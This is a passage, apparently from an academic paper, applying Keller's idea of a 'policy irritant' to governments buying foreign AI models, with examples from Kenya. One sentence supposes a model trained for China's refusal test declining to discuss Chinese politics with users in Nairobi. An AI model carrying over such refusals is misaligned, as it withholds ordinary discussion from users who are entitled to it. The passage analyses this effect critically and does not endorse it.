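Keller (2025), in *From Legal Transplants to Policy Irritants*, argues that research on legal transplants offers little help with cases like Kenya's Chinese-inspired policies. Keller extends Teubner's idea of a legal irritant to a "policy irritant", a policy that is inspired by another country's policy, puts pressure on the recipient's law and may reshape it. The policies were controversial in Kenya because they clashed with features of the legal system that many Kenyans value highly, and in some instances that system forced changes to the policies. Erie and Lin (2025)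 likewise use the movement of Chinese law within Asia to question the standard idea of a transplant.

Buying an AI model could have the same kind of influence. Suppose a health ministry buys a foreign chatbot and accepts the developer's English-language safety test instead of running its own. The chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili, and an injured patient sues. If the court finds that the ministry should have tested the chatbot in Swahili, the ministry will probably demand such a test in its next contract, and the developer will have to change its procedure to win the sale. Both the local law and the foreign test would have changed without anyone borrowing a law.

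The railway is an imperfect guide to this. It runs through Kenya, so Kenyan courts can reach its land, contracts and staff. A software company with no office there could leave the Kenyan market after an unwelcome judgment. The ministry would still be subject to the court, so a country without an AI industry probably has most control through public purchasing. Keller's evidence is also a single case study, in a country whose legal system proved able to resist.

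Companies can export restrictions as well as safeguards. A model trained to pass China's refusal test might also decline to discuss Chinese politics with a user in Nairobi, unless the developer retrained it for export. The mechanism would be the same as in the Brussels effect, because a company that avoids the cost of a second version exports whatever its home government required of the first.

Keller's argument therefore extends the comparison more than it undermines it. Teubner's prediction that a foreign rule and its new surroundings will change each other seems to hold for policies and products too. The statistical evidence on borrowed law is less useful here, because a purchase contract would not appear in data about whole legal systems. It would also be absent from a count of AI laws, so a country could depend heavily on foreign evaluation standards even if its statutes contained none.
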